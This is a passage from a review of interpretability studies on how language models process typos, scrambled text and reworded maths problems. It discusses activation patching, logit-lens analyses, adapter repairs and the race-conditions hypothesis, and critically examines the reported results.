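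The negative correlation for Phi is harder to explain, because the paper describes both divergence and patching recovery as highest in the early layers, which should produce a positive correlation. A sharp drop in divergence after the first layer or two, followed by a rise, would explain it, but the paper reports a flat or falling trend. Neighbouring layers also behave so similarly that the researchers estimate each correlation rests on only 3 to 5 effectively independent observations.

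They later tested Qwen2.5-14B, which passed the first control with 85%. Patching its early layers restored 73% of the answers on average, its middle layers 71% and its late layers 42%. Random noise restored 20.5%, so some of the patches probably worked by disturbing answers that were already close to changing, as nonsense did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

### Larger models and attempted repairs

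Divergence built up more towards the output in larger models. The researchers divided the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers by that in the shallowest third. The ratio was 1.59 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.90 for the 7B model and 4.10 for the 14B model. It was 2.08 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 5.29 for Llama-3-8B, though these two models come from different releases. The order was the same for all six kinds of damage. A higher ratio does not show that larger models read damaged text less well, since the divergence might not affect the answer.

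Labiosa and colleagues also tried to repair the damage with adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a model whose other weights stay fixed. They trained the adapters, usually in five neighbouring layers at a time, on damaged problems with correct solutions. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy on damaged problems, in percentage points, for the three models whose results they considered usable.

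| Model | Layers 0–4 | Layers 5–9 | Layers 8–11 (Qwen) or 10–14 (Phi) | Layers 15–19 | Deepest layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −5.3 | −3.5 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −4.0 | −7.8 | −3.4 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | not tested | −2.7 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

The table only partly supports the abstract's claim that adapters do the most damage in the layers flagged by the diagnostics. In Phi, patching had worked best at layers 1 to 8, but adapters there did less harm than adapters in layers 10 to 19. A different diagnostic, based on weights and gradients, identified Qwen's worst window. When the researchers trained new adapters for Llama and included layers 10 to 14, that window was the worst, at −12.2 points.

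The researchers argue that the harm occurs because an early adapter also changes how the model processes clean text and disturbs every later layer. The earliest adapters did change the hidden states on clean text the most, but they did not lower accuracy the most, so this explanation is incomplete. The training may also have caused some of the harm. Adapting every layer also lowered accuracy on clean problems, by 8 to 14 points. Mistral lost accuracy wherever the adapters were placed, but when the researchers retrained one of them at a lower learning rate, its drop in accuracy disappeared.

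Patching supplies the exact clean state for one problem, while an adapter has to learn one correction that works for all problems. A layer where patching works well can therefore be a bad place for an adapter. The maximum answer length also affected the results. One adapter seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points when answers were limited to 100 tokens, but it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when the limit was 512.

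### Rewordings that change the answer

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, used similar tools on undamaged text. They made 677 pairs of GSM8K problems in which the second version changed the characters' names or rewrote a number, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the new version. Mistral-7B flipped on 45.1% of the pairs, Llama-3-8B on 33.5% and Qwen2.5-7B on 28.8%.

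When only the numbers were rewritten, Mistral's flip rate was 63.1%. A flip requires a correct answer to the original problem, so Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals. Labiosa and colleagues found that a later version of the same model solved 59.6% of clean GSM8K problems. Unless the chosen problems were unusually easy, this small change made Mistral fail nearly every problem it could otherwise solve. That is hard to believe, and errors in the rewriting or scoring may have contributed to the flip rate.

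Using the logit lens, Han and colleagues found that a model's predictions for the two versions of a problem diverged earlier, on average, when the answer flipped than when it didn't. In Mistral, the average layer of divergence was 9.1 for pairs with a flip and 11.6 for other pairs. This difference could come partly from the type of change, because rewritten numbers caused more flips than new names and may also cause earlier divergence.

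They then took the first 60 flips for each model and patched the hidden states at the tokens that differed. Patching corrected 43 of the 60 answers in Llama, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. They call Llama's failures localized, Mistral's distributed and Qwen's entangled.

The result for Qwen, zero corrected answers out of 60, is suspicious. If the two versions of a problem have the same number of tokens, restoring the changed tokens at the start of the model would recreate the original problem, which Qwen had solved. Patching the earliest layers should therefore correct almost every answer. The zero may mean that the positions did not match or that the procedure failed in some other way. Han and colleagues do not report a control that patches every layer, and on Labiosa and colleagues' version of that control, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral also did worse than Llama. *How Transformers Reject Wrong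 Answers* (2026) found no single layer that restored the right answer in LLaMA-2 13B or Mistral 7B, but notes that such a result doesn't show that a computation is spread across many components. Earlier versions of that paper's patching code had failed silently.

Han and colleagues also removed the output of either the attention or the feed-forward part of one layer at a time. If the answer became correct, they inferred that the removed part had contributed to the failure. In Mistral, 27 of the 60 answers could be corrected by removing attention from a single layer, and 21 by removing a single feed-forward part. In Qwen, the figures were 24 and 29. Llama recovered more often than either, with 46 answers corrected by removing a feed-forward part.

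Strangely, removing a feed-forward part corrected 29 of Qwen's answers, while restoring clean states corrected none. With 28 layers to try, some removals may have changed a borderline answer by chance. On average, an answer became correct with only about two of the 28 feed-forward removals. Repeating the test with random disturbances of the same size would show how many of the corrections were due to chance.

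Using the first 60 flips could also affect the results. Every model had at least 60 flips caused by new names, so if the dataset lists those problems first, the sample contains no problems with rewritten numbers.

The repairs had modest effects. Adding the average difference between the hidden states of original and reworded problems corrected 12.2% of all Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. Han and colleagues take this order as support for their three categories, but each category contains only one model, so any other difference between the models could explain it. They don't report how many correct answers the repairs made wrong. This omission may explain why retraining layers 3 to 5 looked helpful in their study, correcting 11.3% of Llama's flips, while Labiosa and colleagues' adapters in nearby layers lowered Llama's overall accuracy.

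### Where the surrounding words come in

None of these comparisons separates the use of a word's letters from the use of its context. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, came closer by looking for neurons and attention heads that are especially active on text with typos. Their results suggest that neurons in either the early or the late layers can support corrections based on nearby text, while those in the middle layers contribute most when a correction depends on the wider context. The heads they found draw on the context broadly instead of focusing on specific tokens, unlike the heads that Wei and colleagues identified by their attention to a word's own pieces. Both the neurons and the heads also help with ordinary text, so they are not specific to correcting typos.

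Patching can also show where neighbouring words start to affect one another. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) compared how strongly a model favoured the correct answer when its written reasoning had all the words shuffled and when the order was kept within groups of three tokens. Patching layers 4 to 12 recovered most of the difference, and patching later layers recovered much less. The second and third tokens of each group contributed much more than the first. This makes sense in a model that attends only to the left, because the first token has no earlier token from its own group to draw on.

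### Reading a word too early

*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) proposes a causal explanation for why models sometimes fail to use context they have received. If John goes fishing and walks to the bank, a model needs "fishing" to work out that "bank" means a riverbank. The answer to a later question about whether he can withdraw cash there depends on that meaning. The model works out the meaning and processes the question across the same layers. If it uses the hidden state of "bank" to process the question before that state reflects the right meaning, it may answer as though John had gone to a financial institution.

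They call this the race conditions hypothesis, after a type of software error in which the result depends on which of two parallel processes finishes first. The hypothesis is that the question's tokens can use information about "bank" only within a limited range of layers, and that errors occur when the model has not settled the word's meaning by the end of that range.

To test the hypothesis, Lepori and colleagues put up to five random Wikipedia sentences around a clue such as "I am holding a fishing rod". Gemma-2-9B had to answer two yes-or-no questions correctly, one about each meaning of the ambiguous word, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They used similar tests for renamed capital cities and for the gender of people in various professions. The extra sentences lowered accuracy sharply in all three tests.

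Attention to the key word peaked in the middle layers. The logit lens began to distinguish correct from incorrect answers at about layer 20. Both findings fit the idea that only a limited range of layers matters, but they are only correlations. The researchers therefore blocked attention to selected sentences in five layers at a time. Blocking the clue lowered accuracy and blocking the extra sentences raised it, but only in the first half of the model. This is good causal evidence that the model uses the clue early and that later layers can't make up for missing it.

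There is weaker evidence that the errors occur because the model works out the ambiguous word's meaning too late. The researchers used a technique called Patchscopes, copying the word's hidden state into a separate prompt that made the model describe its meaning. Extra sentences made the correct meaning appear at a later layer. But they may also weaken the clue's influence so much that the model never settles on the right meaning, and blocking the extra sentences would help in that case too.

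Back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, is a more direct test. If the later state of "bank" contains the right meaning, copying it back makes that meaning available early enough for later layers to use. A successful result would still need a control, because the copied state goes through some layers twice and the extra processing could itself produce the result.

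In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested a related assumption, that intermediate facts become readable in the hidden states before the final answer. They used questions that require a chain of facts, such as the capital of the country where a certain landmark stands, where the country is the intermediate fact. The assumption held for questions with two steps, but often not for longer ones. In four-step questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate fact appeared at layer 5.6.

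The answer can therefore appear before the facts that should lead to it, perhaps because the words of the question already suggest it. This weakens any general claim that a model must complete its steps in order, but it doesn't refute the race conditions hypothesis, because these questions rely on facts learned in training, whereas Lepori and colleagues' depend on a clue in the prompt.

### What a successful patch establishes

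If patching in a clean hidden state at layer 5 corrects an answer, then that state and the rest of the patched run were together sufficient for the later layers to produce the right answer. The patch does not show how the clean run produced the state, or which part of the state mattered. Clean states at several layers can each be sufficient, since each layer passes information to the next.

These experiments also patch cases the model got wrong. Showing that a hidden state from the clean word "doctor" corrects a model's misreading of "doctro" does not explain how the model reads "doctro" correctly on other occasions. Patching in the opposite direction, by putting hidden states from a corrupted run into a clean one, would be more informative. Liu and colleagues did this in their work on chains of facts and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. An experimenter could also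 take a typo that a model reads correctly, disable the heads or layers thought to recover the word, and see whether the model then misreads it. Disabling the same parts on clean text would show whether they matter specifically for typos.

The patching results for damaged text come from GPT-2 and open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They may not apply to much larger models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner, which performed best on scrambled words. Qwen3-30B would be more practical to test first, because it solved some fully scrambled problems and failed others, giving an experimenter plenty of both to compare.
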